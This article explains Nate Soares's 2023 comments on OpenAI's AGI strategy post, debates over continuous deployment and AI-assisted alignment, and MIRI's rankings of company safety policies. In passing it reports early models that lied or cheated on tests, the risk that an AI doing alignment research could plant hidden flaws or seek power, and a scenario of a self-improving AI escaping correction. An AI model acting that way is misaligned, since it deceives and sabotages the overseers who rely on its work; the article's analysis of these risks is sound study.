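# Nate Soares's 2023 Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and Beyond"

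## Altman's draft, Soares's comments and what changed in the published text

*Planning for AGI and beyond* is a strategy statement that Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, published on 24 February 2023. It explains how OpenAI meant to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Altman defined as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and how the company hoped to handle the dangers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had commented on a draft. On 3 March, he published his comments on some two dozen passages, alongside the draft and final wording of each, and restated several of his objections more harshly.

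OpenAI had become famous only weeks before, after releasing the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT 'breaks capitalism'* (Bove, 2023) reported that ChatGPT reached a million users in as little as five days. OpenAI's 2018 Charter had already given the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Altman's phrase "generally smarter than humans" is looser and harder to check than the Charter's definition.

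MIRI is much smaller and gloomier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Malo Bourgon*, a profile of MIRI's current chief executive, describes it as a nonprofit founded in 2000 whose research helped establish the field of AI alignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers, or humanity, actually want. People in the field contrast it with capabilities, which are what a system can do, whether or not it is safe. Soares worked as a software engineer at Google before joining MIRI, and according to MIRI's *Our Team* he is the main author of most of its technical agenda on the foundations of agency. He had been executive director, but when he published his comments, MIRI was one month into a trial handover to Bourgon. It made the handover official in June 2023, and Soares became president.

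### What Altman published

The version on OpenAI's website opens with three principles. Altman wanted AGI to help humanity flourish as fully as possible and to be "an amplifier of humanity". He wanted its benefits, access to it and its governance to be shared widely and fairly. He also wanted the world to get through "massive risks", which he thought meant releasing weaker versions of the technology and learning from them to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios. In these scenarios, people must succeed at the first attempt because they cannot undo a failure.

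Most of the short-term programme follows from that view of risk. Under a policy of continuous deployment, OpenAI would release successively stronger systems and gain experience from their use. Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes are still fairly low. He added that expert predictions in new fields are mostly wrong, so planning "in a vacuum" is very difficult. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business decisions* reports that Altman later traced the policy to the argument over releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. He now thinks the fears about GPT-2 were overblown.

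Altman also promised growing caution. He wrote that some people in the field consider the risks of AGI fictitious, but "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". He paired deployment with work on making models more aligned and steerable, with users free to adjust a model's behaviour within wide limits set by society. He hoped for a global conversation about how to govern the systems, distribute their proceeds and share access to them. He pointed to OpenAI's legal structure as a safeguard, since it capped shareholders' returns and gave a nonprofit the power to override the for-profit interests. The structure also included OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. The Charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

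The short-term part ends with the passage most like a set of rules. Altman thought that developers such as OpenAI should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and said the company would discuss this further later in the year. He wrote that at some point outside review might also have to come before training, and the most advanced developers might have to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models. He called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model safe to release or withdraw it from use. He also thought major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. He gave no thresholds for any of these proposals, and said only that limits on computing power "may be important".

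In the long term, Altman saw the first AGI as one point on a continuum, with progress probably continuing towards superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans in all the abilities that matter. He wrote that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world", and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead could do the same. An AGI able to speed up its own development might bring major changes surprisingly quickly. Altman thought a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, would be easier to make safe than a sudden one. He expected that AGI developers would have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. He added in a note that many at OpenAI considered early AGI with a slow takeoff the safest combination, partly because delay would let spare computing power accumulate and make a sudden jump more likely.

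### How Soares set out the exchange

For each passage, Soares printed Altman's draft, then his own comment, then the published wording, with Altman's deletions in red and additions in blue. He fixed typos and added links in his comments but otherwise left them unchanged. Under nine of the passages he added a note labelled "blunter follow-up", which restated his point where he thought the final text did not fully reflect it.

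Soares withheld some of the draft's original wording at Altman's request. He did not want to spread a private draft online merely because someone had shared it with him. Five of the passages have gaps as a result, and in two of them he withheld the whole draft passage and gave only a short description of it.

He published because the conversation he had wanted never started. He had hoped his comments would spark some back-and-forth with Altman, and they did not. His guess was that he had phrased his disagreements too softly and mixed in so much approval that they looked minor, when in fact he considered them "pretty major". He did not expect a blunt claim to convert Altman on the spot. He did think the two were likelier to converge over time if Altman understood the claims, knew that Soares still held them and felt free to push back. (Some readers had other explanations for the silence.)

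Soares kept the praise in because he thought it worth reinforcing whatever process had produced the more reasonable paragraphs. In the draft, he had given a "+1" to Altman's sentence about becoming more cautious as systems approach AGI. But in the follow-up he explained that his +1s did not mean he thought OpenAI's corporate culture had absorbed the points. As things stood, he wrote, the company looked "on track to get everyone killed". The original comments alone give a much friendlier picture of what he thought.

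### The edits

Soares's post has 23 entries, and Altman changed the draft's wording in 15 of them. Some of the changes shift the meaning, while others are trivial. For example, Altman cut "more" from "increasingly more cautious", and the closing passage about the transition to superintelligence had, by Soares's description, read much the same in the draft.

In the draft, Altman wanted AGI to be "an amplifier of human will". Soares replied that a wonderful future is fragile and would take more than increasing everyone's power at once. He suggested "all the best parts of humanity" as the thing to amplify, which he could fully support. Altman published "an amplifier of humanity", which dropped the word Soares disliked but also removed the only hint of what AGI would amplify. In his follow-up, Soares called the new phrase an applause light, meaning a phrase that wins approval without committing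 its author to anything definite. He said he could endorse it on a charitable reading, though Altman's sentence doesn't require that reading. It amounts to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky under which a superintelligence would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

Altman did give some ground on the principle about risk. He had written that OpenAI must deploy weaker systems "in order to avoid" a one-shot scenario. Soares commented that deployment does not help with the one-shot problems he foresaw. The published text changes "avoid" to "minimize" and "scenario" to "scenarios", which leaves open the possibility that a few will remain. Altman still presents deploying weaker systems as the remedy, although Soares had questioned whether it is one at all.

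One edit follows Soares's comment so closely that coincidence seems unlikely. Altman's draft called it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capabilities separately, since OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Soares agreed that the two are often connected but objected that capabilities had traditionally run far ahead. He wrote that if developers carried on at the current "capabilities/alignment ratio", or even a slightly better one, "we die". Altman then added that it is important "that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases", but did not say by how much. A developer could therefore satisfy Altman's sentence and still be on the path Soares thought fatal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field makes one unit of safety progress for every ten of capability in one year, and two for every fifteen in the next. The ratio rises by a third,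 but safety falls behind by thirteen units in the second year, compared with nine in the first.

Altman's draft said that a gradual transition "allows us to learn as much as we can from our deployments". In another comment, Soares pointed out that there are other ways to learn from a system, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Altman removed the clause about learning instead of adding interpretability to it, and kept the rest of the sentence, which was about society and AI evolving together. Elsewhere in the published post, Altman still recommends "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", so we can infer little about his strategy from the cut.

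Altman wrote in the draft that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift at some point, "in which case we would significantly change our plans". Soares found this too vague to understand and asked him to spell it out. In the published text, Altman added "around continuous deployment". This narrowed the promise from one that might have covered any of OpenAI's plans, including what it trained, to one that covers only its release policy. Altman still did not specify what evidence would show that the balance had shifted, who would judge it, or what OpenAI would do instead. Soares asked only for clarity here and did not propose conditions under which OpenAI should stop.

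The last entry concerns a sentence that Altman deleted. Soares withheld its wording but said that it referred to *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI's plan for the technical problem. Under that plan, OpenAI would train models on human feedback to follow both explicit instructions and implicit expectations such as truthfulness, train models to help people judge work too difficult to judge unaided, and train models to do alignment research themselves, until they could take over almost all of the intellectual labour. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, described this as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". Soares told Altman that it basically does not work unless the early systems are already very aligned. OpenAI's researchers had conceded something close to this in the plan's list of limitations, writing that the least capable models able to help might already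 be too dangerous if not properly aligned.

Although the sentence is gone, the plan remains in the published post, which says that OpenAI will use AI to help humans evaluate complex models and later to come up with better alignment techniques. The deletion of a definition may matter more. Altman's draft defined aligned models as ones that "reliably follow their users' intentions", and Soares commented that a good deal of important safety work lay outside this approach. The published post drops this definition and doesn't replace it.

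Altman left eight passages unchanged, including four that Soares had objected to, and these four are close to the centre of the dispute. Two explain why a gradual transition is better, and a third is about slower takeoff. Soares doubted that continuous deployment would smooth out the sharp changes he expected. The fourth is the principle of wide access and shared governance. Soares supported sharing the benefits but thought it reckless to share access early, because he expected the first AGIs to be capable of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower everyone else. He thought equal access should wait until the end of the acute risk period, when someone could still destroy the world by building unsafe AI.

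Soares judged that Altman had deleted text and occasionally rephrased it "so as to admit more models (sometimes including mine)", but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his own beliefs on the important disagreements. The edits fit that description well, since both men could accept "minimize" and "amplifier of humanity". Still, the judgment is partly a guess about Altman's thinking, based on changes in wording and the lack of a reply.

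### Other hands in the draft

Altman's edits to passages Soares had commented on were not necessarily responses to the comments. Altman changed ten of the 14 passages where Soares had raised a doubt, a qualification or a request (71 per cent), but he also changed five of the nine that Soares had simply approved of (56 per cent). For instance, he cut a sentence calling the creation of AGI "a tremendous shared triumph", which Soares had marked with a +1. These numbers are tiny, and some of the changes in both groups are cosmetic. Altman was evidently revising the whole text for his own reasons or other people's.

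Altman thanked ten named reviewers, including Soares, as well as the OpenAI team. The other reviewers included Kevin Scott and Brad Smith, both executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor; Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who then sat on OpenAI's board; and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit much later (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Any of them might have objected to "human will" or asked for the words "to advance safety", which Altman added to his sentence about the stop-and-assist clause, but their comments are not public.

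Soares also printed only the passages he had commented on, so outsiders cannot compare them with the rest of the draft. He has no entry for the paragraph on audits, limits on computing power and standards for stopping a training run. It may have been in the draft without Soares commenting on it, or Altman may have added it later, perhaps at another reviewer's urging. The sentence about the ratio of safety to capability progress is the only addition that can be credited to Soares with much confidence, because it addresses his comment in his own terms.

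## What Soares and Altman disagreed about

Soares and Altman disagreed about how to survive the transition to superintelligence. Both expected superintelligence and thought that a misaligned one could do terrible damage. Soares also agreed with Altman that stopping AGI development forever is neither possible nor desirable.

### Continuous deployment

Altman argues for continuous deployment because it allows learning from AI systems while they are still too weak to do irreparable harm. If AGI then arrives as one more step in a long series, he expects fewer of its problems to be new.

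Soares expected sharp changes that had little to do with anyone's release policy. He said he was only recording the prediction, not arguing for it, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Suppose an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own successors. It could go from useful to overwhelmingly powerful inside the developer's data centre between one release and the next, and the public's experience with the previous model would do nothing to slow it. The lessons from earlier models might not carry over either, because operators can learn little from a system too weak to overpower them about what a stronger one would do. Soares wrote that problems that must be solved on the first try take "a bunch more" than releasing weak systems, and that no leading developer was on track to acquire the rest.

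Soares also suspected that Altman's argument was "a rationalization for continuing to do the fun/cool work" of advancing capabilities. The argument could still be sound even if OpenAI had that motive.

In 2025, OpenAI attributed the divide between the two camps to whether they expected AI progress to be sudden or continuous. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company wrote that it used to picture AGI as a moment when AI systems would suddenly go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that is right, developers can only practise for the moment by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-2. If progress is continuous, they learn how to make the next system safe by working with the current one. OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test", because people saw a setback or a learning opportunity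 depending on which kind of progress they expected. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at the company, accused it of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported his complaint that the new account makes OpenAI more inclined to release models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

OpenAI inferred too much from the continuity of AI progress. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives its author's views and not the whole institute's, points out that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend. A trend can be predictable and still be ruinously fast. OpenAI itself wrote that the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. Altman had said in 2023 that even a transition with a slow start would probably go "pretty quickly in the final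 stages", and Soares gave that passage a +1.

The dispute therefore depends on how long people will have between systems weak enough to learn from safely and systems too strong to correct, and on whether lessons from the first apply to the second. Altman's policy looks good if they have years, but it helps very little if they have weeks. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes capabilities as still improving exponentially, possibly with a recent upward bend as developers start using AI to speed up AI development. The curve has been fairly smooth so far, but the bend, if it is real, comes from the process that worries Soares.

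### The argument about unused computing power

In his note on takeoff, Altman gave another reason for not waiting. He argued that an early AGI would have less spare computing power, or "compute overhang", available to it, and so would probably take off more slowly.

The idea is that chips improve every year, whether or not anyone knows how to build AGI. If developers learn how to build it early, the first AGI will need most of the hardware they can get, and it can't grow until they get more. If they learn later, they will already have far more hardware than it needs. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips and an AGI needs 10,000 to run, so the developer can run two copies. If ten years of progress in chips cuts the requirement to 100, the developer can run 200 copies on the same number of chips on the first day. Altman also thought that shorter timelines would make it easier for developers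 to coordinate.

Readers soon found gaps in this argument. The example depends on research stopping for ten years while chip factories keep producing. If AGI instead takes ten years of steady work because it needs ever larger models, there may be no idle hardware at the end. An early AGI does not guarantee a slow takeoff either, since developers who have not yet spent all they could on hardware can scale up quickly by buying more. Readers also pointed out that ChatGPT had sped up the race between AI companies. They thought the release had both brought AGI nearer and made coordination harder.

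Some later cited Altman's fundraising for chip manufacturing as a sign that his argument about spare computing power was an excuse. That goes a little too far, because a developer who uses chips as fast as the factories make them leaves none idle. Whether the fundraising conflicts with the argument depends on whether AGI requires more hardware or a new idea. If a single new idea could make existing chips far more productive, every chip built beforehand would make the resulting jump in capabilities larger, and Altman's argument would count against building more of them.

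### Safety and capabilities

Altman claimed that safety and capabilities advance together, and InstructGPT was a good example. OpenAI trained this version of GPT-3 on human feedback to follow instructions, which made it both better behaved and more useful. According to OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan, people preferred InstructGPT to an untuned model 100 times larger. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI also trained a model to criticize its own summaries, and people who saw its criticisms found 50 per cent more flaws on average.

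Soares objected to how far capabilities had run ahead of alignment. He wrote that if capabilities stood still, there would be "many years' worth of alignment work" to catch up on, for example in interpretability. A developer could do that work without building stronger models, and could keep private any results that might help others build them. OpenAI had conceded in the same plan that it was underinvested in interpretability. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*, a critique from December 2022, puts the company's staff at about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment.

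The best reply to Soares is that researchers might spend those years on the wrong kind of system. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI and a co-author of its plan, gave an example, though he didn't intend it as an argument against pausing. Leike (2022) wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that a few years earlier, the most likely route to AGI had seemed to be agents trained from scratch in games, which would know little about human values. Language models learn a great deal about human values from text, and they proved surprisingly easy to train to behave more nicely. If researchers had paused when game-playing agents seemed the most likely route and spent a decade aligning those, they would have learned much less of use.

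Soares therefore needs lessons from existing models to carry over to later ones, as does Altman's case for continuous deployment. Releasing weak systems and pausing to study them are both informative if the lessons carry over well, but neither helps much if they don't. Soares could answer that knowledge of how networks work inside will last longer than knowledge of how customers use them. That seems plausible, but the exchange contains no evidence either way.

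Later results show that Altman was right that capability and alignment can improve together, but the gap Soares described remains. Leike, who has since moved to the rival AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that several early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) had lied or cheated on tests. Anthropic then measured its models by having one AI system try to provoke bad behaviour and another judge the outcome. Its models improved markedly between May and November 2025, which Leike credits to fairly simple changes in training. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* also finds that more capable models are better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

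### Using AI to align AI

Soares gave no argument for his view that OpenAI's plan fails unless the early systems are already very aligned, though he said he had drafts on the subject. Leike had published a long defence of the plan three months earlier.

Leike proposed building a system that could make faster progress on alignment research than people can, then using it to make its successor better aligned than itself. He was not proposing to solve alignment once and for all. Such a system could be narrow. It would not need internet access, a lasting memory or long-term goals of its own, and it could be worse than people at most things. Since OpenAI would not be selling it in competition with less careful products, the expense of safeguards would matter less. Above all, people would not have to trust it, because they would check its work and throw out whatever they couldn't evaluate.

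This works only if checking alignment research is easier than doing it. Leike thought that checking is easier in most fields. For example, people can tell who is winning a match without being able to play in it, and can compare smartphones without being able to build one. His closest comparison was with NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes at least 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours in total to review, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree about 62 per cent of the time. Leike also reported 94 per cent agreement on accepting the top-rated papers, which is better evidence, at least for papers by people who are not trying to sabotage the field.

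Leike acknowledged the risk of sabotage. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick will approve the code. Leike also accepted that AI systems might try to gain power through automated alignment research, since that research shapes the next generation of systems. Soares's condition matters most here. Leike's "sufficiently aligned" is enough only if people can catch deliberate flaws in the work of a system they distrust. Otherwise, they have to make the system trustworthy before it starts, which is the problem they wanted its help with.

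Leike also answered an objection he attributed to MIRI and researchers close to it: good alignment research takes such general planning ability that any system capable of it is already dangerous. He replied that much weaker systems could help, and imagined one that proves mathematical theorems. A separate program can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. But a lot of alignment research doesn't consist of proving theorems. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* takes a position between the two. He is optimistic about automating research that people can test by experiment or formal methods, and hopes that doing a great deal of it would help people safely automate the more conceptual work.

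Another worry is that an assistant able to speed up alignment research would also speed up capabilities research. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* predicts that companies in a race will use it mainly for capabilities. Leike expected people to automate AI research anyway. He thought that once machines did the research, a company could put more computing power into alignment whenever alignment methods fell short. He considered this easier than asking colleagues to stop work they find exciting. The company would still have to be willing to shift the computing power.

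OpenAI wrote in 2025 that using greater intelligence to align superintelligence was "not yet proven". By January 2026, according to Leike, Anthropic's model Claude wrote almost all of his team's research code and did most of the reading of test transcripts. The team had made little progress on what he called hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear measure of success, and he still considered the problem of aligning systems whose actions people can't follow unsolved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". This is mildly encouraging about Soares's condition, but it applies to systems that people can still read and correct, and Soares was worried about the systems that would come after them.

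### Access, governance and CEV

In the published text, OpenAI argues for wider use of AI partly because it decentralizes power. Soares compared giving everyone equal access before the acute risk period ends to putting "a nuclear bomb in every household".

Soares doubted shared governance in both the long run and the short run. He imagined a future in which people run thousands of copies of their own brains at a thousand times normal speed, and thought it would be dystopian to subject them to the will of today's taxpayers. In the short run, he thought design by committee was a bad way to avert the destruction of the world. He also expected a pretty bad result if everyone voted for their favourite form of government and an AGI imposed the winner.

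Soares preferred coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which counts everyone's will after idealizing it, rather than through a ballot. He interpreted Altman's line that humanity should determine its own future in terms of CEV. He opposed a small group ruling the world directly and favoured running an AI that carries out CEV. He added that nobody should try to design such an AI under time pressure, or launch an AGI alone because they had convinced themselves that it would carry out CEV.

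Soares also thought that if someone was building superweapons and governments failed to respond, it was acceptable in the meantime for others to secretly build technology to thwart that effort or buy time. He preferred that governments do this, and he ruled out any project that itself put people at great risk. He warned that people who believe their powerful technology doesn't pose such a risk are often wrong.

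Technology that can stop every dangerous AI project gives its owners great power over people who never agreed to it, even if the owners call it defensive. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) doesn't supply that consent, because it is based on what people would want under ideal conditions. Someone has to decide how to work that out, and everyone else would have to rely on the builders' judgment.

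Altman has since argued harder for sharing AGI broadly. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described a choice between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and people holding decentralized power, and wanted democratic processes to settle the key decisions. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, quotes Altman's personal blog, which says that AGI has a "ring of power" quality and that the only solution is to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, set the goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI".

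But giving people access to a model doesn't give them control over it. The Decoder observed that Altman does not propose competing providers as the alternative to concentration, so OpenAI can remain a central supplier and still call the result decentralized. Soares's comparison is also weak here, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a request or cut off a customer, while nobody can do that with a bomb already in the house. Using this power more makes access safer but leaves customers with less power of their own.

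The two positions depend on different guesses about whether defence can keep up with attack. If people with ordinary access to AI can protect themselves as fast as others can threaten them, wide distribution is a good safeguard against tyranny. If one user in a billion can do irreparable harm, the good intentions of the others don't help, and somebody must be able to say no. Altman has moved a little towards the second view. He gave the example of models that make it easier to create a new pathogen, and said he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

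### How plainly Altman spoke

Soares wrote "hooray" beside Altman's promise to treat the risks as existential. He was glad that Altman had made the promise publicly but strongly doubted that OpenAI would act on it. His statement that the company was on track "to get everyone killed" was an overall judgment, and he offered no evidence about what went on inside OpenAI.

In several other comments, Soares asked Altman to say more. He thought the post undersold what AGI would bring, and listed nanotechnology, uploaded minds and interstellar probes among the things he expected to follow. He didn't mind Altman leaving out the stranger ones, but thought it would be virtuous to mention any that Altman also expected within 50 years of AGI. Altman had listed misuse and accidents together, but Soares considered accidents a much greater risk. He wondered what sharing information about progress would involve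 in practice, and wanted a proposal for public consultation detailed enough to endorse or criticize. He also found Altman's description of when plans would change too vague to understand.

Altman could fairly say that vagueness suits the subject, because a company that fixes its conditions for stopping too early may fix the wrong ones. But a company can revise published conditions, and outsiders can then see the change. If it publishes none, they have nothing to hold it to. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) compares the post to an oil company that keeps pumping while planning to do an amazing job at some indefinite point in the future, and asks whether such a company would wait for a final proof of danger that never comes. Those who trust OpenAI to recognize when to stop, and to do so against its commercial interest, will mind the vagueness much less than Soares did.

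Altman came closest to being specific when he called for public standards on when to stop a training run. Soares's post includes no comment on that passage, and MIRI made its fuller argument about stopping in October 2023. OpenAI's later promises are stronger but hardly more exact. Altman and Pachocki want an international organization that could slow frontier development "when needed", and in another essay OpenAI promises to withhold further scaling unilaterally "as needed".

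## MIRI's public assessments of AI companies' plans

In December 2022, three months before Soares published his comments on Altman's post, Rob Bensinger's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* relayed Soares and Yudkowsky's "strong support" for OpenAI's decision to publish its plan, though they thought the plan was wrong. OpenAI's 2022 plan was to have AI systems help align their successors. Bensinger also challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans.

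### The December 2022 challenge

Bensinger wanted companies to write plans, even though he did not expect events to follow them. Writing a plan would make a company state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people could notice if some of them conflicted or if new evidence had overturned one. Outsiders could debate the plans, and companies might compete to have the most sensible one. He wanted more than a promise to build AGI first and be conscientious about safety afterwards, but he accepted that a company might leave out details that would help others build AGI, or describe several branches if it was unsure about something important.

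Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. Soares guessed that individual employees had plans or pieces of plans, but that the companies had not agreed on any of them. Bensinger had not checked with either company, and he said he hoped Yudkowsky and Soares were completely wrong.

He also asked readers to write their own criticisms of OpenAI's plan before MIRI published any, to test whether the field still needed MIRI to find the flaws. One reader spent about two hours on this and listed hidden assumptions in the plan. For example, if each AI system is to help align the next, either capabilities researchers must wait for alignment to catch up, or the current system must stay harmless while they continue. The reader found no sign that OpenAI had a procedure for making them wait. The same reader argued that if there is enough time to solve alignment with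 AI assistants that everyone uses, there is enough time without them. Someone else pointed out that the assistants might shift research towards alignment by just enough to matter, and the first reader conceded that the claim was false as written. Bensinger had hoped a public plan would lead to roughly this kind of discussion.

By 21 March 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind's alignment team had all recently published plans. There is no evidence that the challenge prompted any of these plans. Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* describes a kind of alignment problem that he could not find in any of the three, and he called the post a fragment of his own answer to the challenge.

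Soares's comments on Altman's post came out between the challenge and *Deep Deceptiveness*, and they follow the same pattern of welcoming publication while disputing the content. The main difference is that he first made them in private. Readers of the challenge on the Effective Altruism Forum had asked why MIRI had not shown it to the companies beforehand. Bensinger replied that sending drafts should be optional, because critics would write less if they had to clear everything with their subjects. He preferred that people make mistakes in public and let others correct them. One reader objected that the community takes MIRI seriously whatever it writes, so its mistakes can silence less prominent people who disagree. That is a fair complaint, because the post's main factual claim was an impression that MIRI might have been able to check by email. However, Soares's private comments to Altman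 led to no discussion.

Another reader asked what MIRI's own plan was. Bensinger answered that MIRI had no plan for solving alignment. It had put everything into the research directions it pursued from 2017 to 2020, then concluded that they were progressing too slowly. Since then it had made sure that ideas with even "a tiny scrap of hope" got funding, but had found none worth reorganizing itself around. Bensinger thought that companies trying to build AGI needed a plan in a way that MIRI did not, since MIRI was not pushing capabilities forward.

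This answers the charge of hypocrisy, because the duty to have a plan comes from creating the danger. It is less helpful to a company that accepts the criticism and wants to know what to do instead. Bensinger recommended that such companies look for the easiest-to-align action that would end the acute risk period. Another commenter found this alarming because doing it well would take very good judgment, and the commenter thought capabilities researchers had shown poor judgment by choosing that work. In 2024, MIRI instead made its objective convincing major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide.

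### Three rankings of the same policies

In October 2023, the British government asked seven companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas before its AI Safety Summit. It also published a list of 42 practices it thought they should follow. Soares reviewed six of the replies in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, leaving out Inflection, a late addition. He included a second opinion from Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely.

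The Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) in Cambridge published another assessment of the same six companies, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. The review gave companies two points for each practice they met, one for each they might have met and none for the rest. Fifteen people did the scoring, and at least two checked every score.

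| Company | Soares | Gray | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | Joint 1st | 82% (B) |
| OpenAI | 2nd | Joint 1st | 74% (C) |
| DeepMind | 3rd | 3rd | 75% (C) |
| Microsoft | 4th | 4th | 75% (C) |
| Amazon | 5th | 5th | 58% (E) |
| Meta | 6th | 6th | 48% (F) |

All three put Amazon and Meta at the bottom, and none ranked another company above Anthropic. They differ most on OpenAI, which CFI's reviewers marked down because it had announced a policy on scaling up its systems but not yet published it. Gray credited OpenAI for admitting that existing methods would not align a superintelligence and for predicting what it would take to solve the problem. He thought its goal of solving it in four years was "wildly unrealistic", but he wanted other companies to publish plans that could also turn out to be wrong. CFI's order for the middle companies means little, because one point out of 84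 separates OpenAI from DeepMind and Microsoft.

The reviewers also asked different questions. CFI's reviewers asked whether each company was doing what the government had requested, so a company could score well even if the request was poor. They noticed that all six companies had met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety" and suspected that the government had worded it too loosely. Soares asked whether the policies were adequate to the danger and concluded that none came close. In a footnote, he gave every company an F, though some got "a much higher F grade than others".

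Soares put Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI because he thought Anthropic took ASL-4 more seriously as a possibility and gave it "more lip service". ASL-4 is one of the higher danger levels in Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards the company would need as its models became more dangerous.

### Reversing the default

Soares thought there was no responsible way to scale up frontier AI at the time. He was glad that companies had begun to write down conditions for pausing, but he objected that even the most conscientious developers planned to keep building stronger systems by default, stopping only if certain vague conditions were met. He wanted them instead to promise not to increase capabilities or computing power "unless we really need to", and to list the signs that would show they needed to.

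The choice of default matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the result is ambiguous. If the developer has promised to stop only on clear signs of danger, it trains the next model. Under Soares's rule it holds off, because an ambiguous result doesn't show that it needs a stronger model. His rule also gives some protection against dangers nobody has thought to test for.

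But Soares left the list of signs blank. A developer could write that it needs to scale up whenever a rival is about to overtake it, and the race would continue as before. A strict list could make progress impossible, since developers may be unable to show that a larger system is safe without building it. Soares would not have minded that much, as his wider views went far beyond his comments on Altman's post. He wanted an indefinite pause on progress towards AGI, and thought companies' tests of their models were useful mainly because they might make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner. He urged governments to limit computing power, monitor chips and halt the development of better ones. He also asked what they would do if the leading companies said they could not proceed safely and small research groups were not far behind.

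Soares proposed that a panel of independent actuaries estimate the risk from each major developer, separately from any benefits it promised, so that governments would not rely on the companies' own claims about how careful they were. Governments could use the estimates to decide whether to let a company continue. In principle, they could also charge the company an insurance premium and immediately pay the money to everyone on Earth, since everyone is at risk.

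Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing all 8 billion people, and the panel values a life at $1 million. The annual premium would be $80 trillion, which no company could pay, so the scheme would amount to a ban. If the panel put the chance at one in a million, the premium would be $8 billion, which the largest companies could afford. Actuaries usually work from records of past losses, and there are none for human extinction. The panel would have to choose between these numbers by judging the same arguments that Soares and Altman disagree about, though unlike the companies, it would have no stake in the answer.

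### How much the grades are worth

Soares said he had judged the policies "on a skim", supplemented by what he already knew of the companies. In an earlier draft he ranked Microsoft above DeepMind, because DeepMind seemed to steer the discussion towards short-term worries about bias. Gray thought DeepMind's answers were at least as good in all nine areas. He pointed out that DeepMind had mentioned the danger that someone could use its AI to make a bioweapon, while Microsoft never brought up catastrophes. Soares was persuaded and swapped their rankings.

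He deserves credit for publishing the correction, but the swap also suggests that other rankings might have changed if he had read more closely. The review still describes Microsoft as coming close to paying lip service to the right ideals, or narrowly managing it, and DeepMind as falling short, which fits the old order better than the new one.

An F for everyone gives companies little reason to improve. CFI's reviewers hoped their scores would encourage a "race to the top", and a company could see from them which practices it had missed. To pass Soares's test, a company would have had to give up its main business, or at least stop expanding it. His ranking does give credit for smaller improvements, but headline writers will notice the F. The F was still honest, because a pass would have implied that he thought some company's policy was good enough.

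Gray complained that written policies give little to assess unless a company says something plainly foolish. For example, a company that offers up to $20,000 for finding a security flaw isn't clearly safer than one that offers up to $15,000. He and Soares therefore also looked at the companies' records and other statements, and Soares wrote that what matters is "their actual behavior on the ground".

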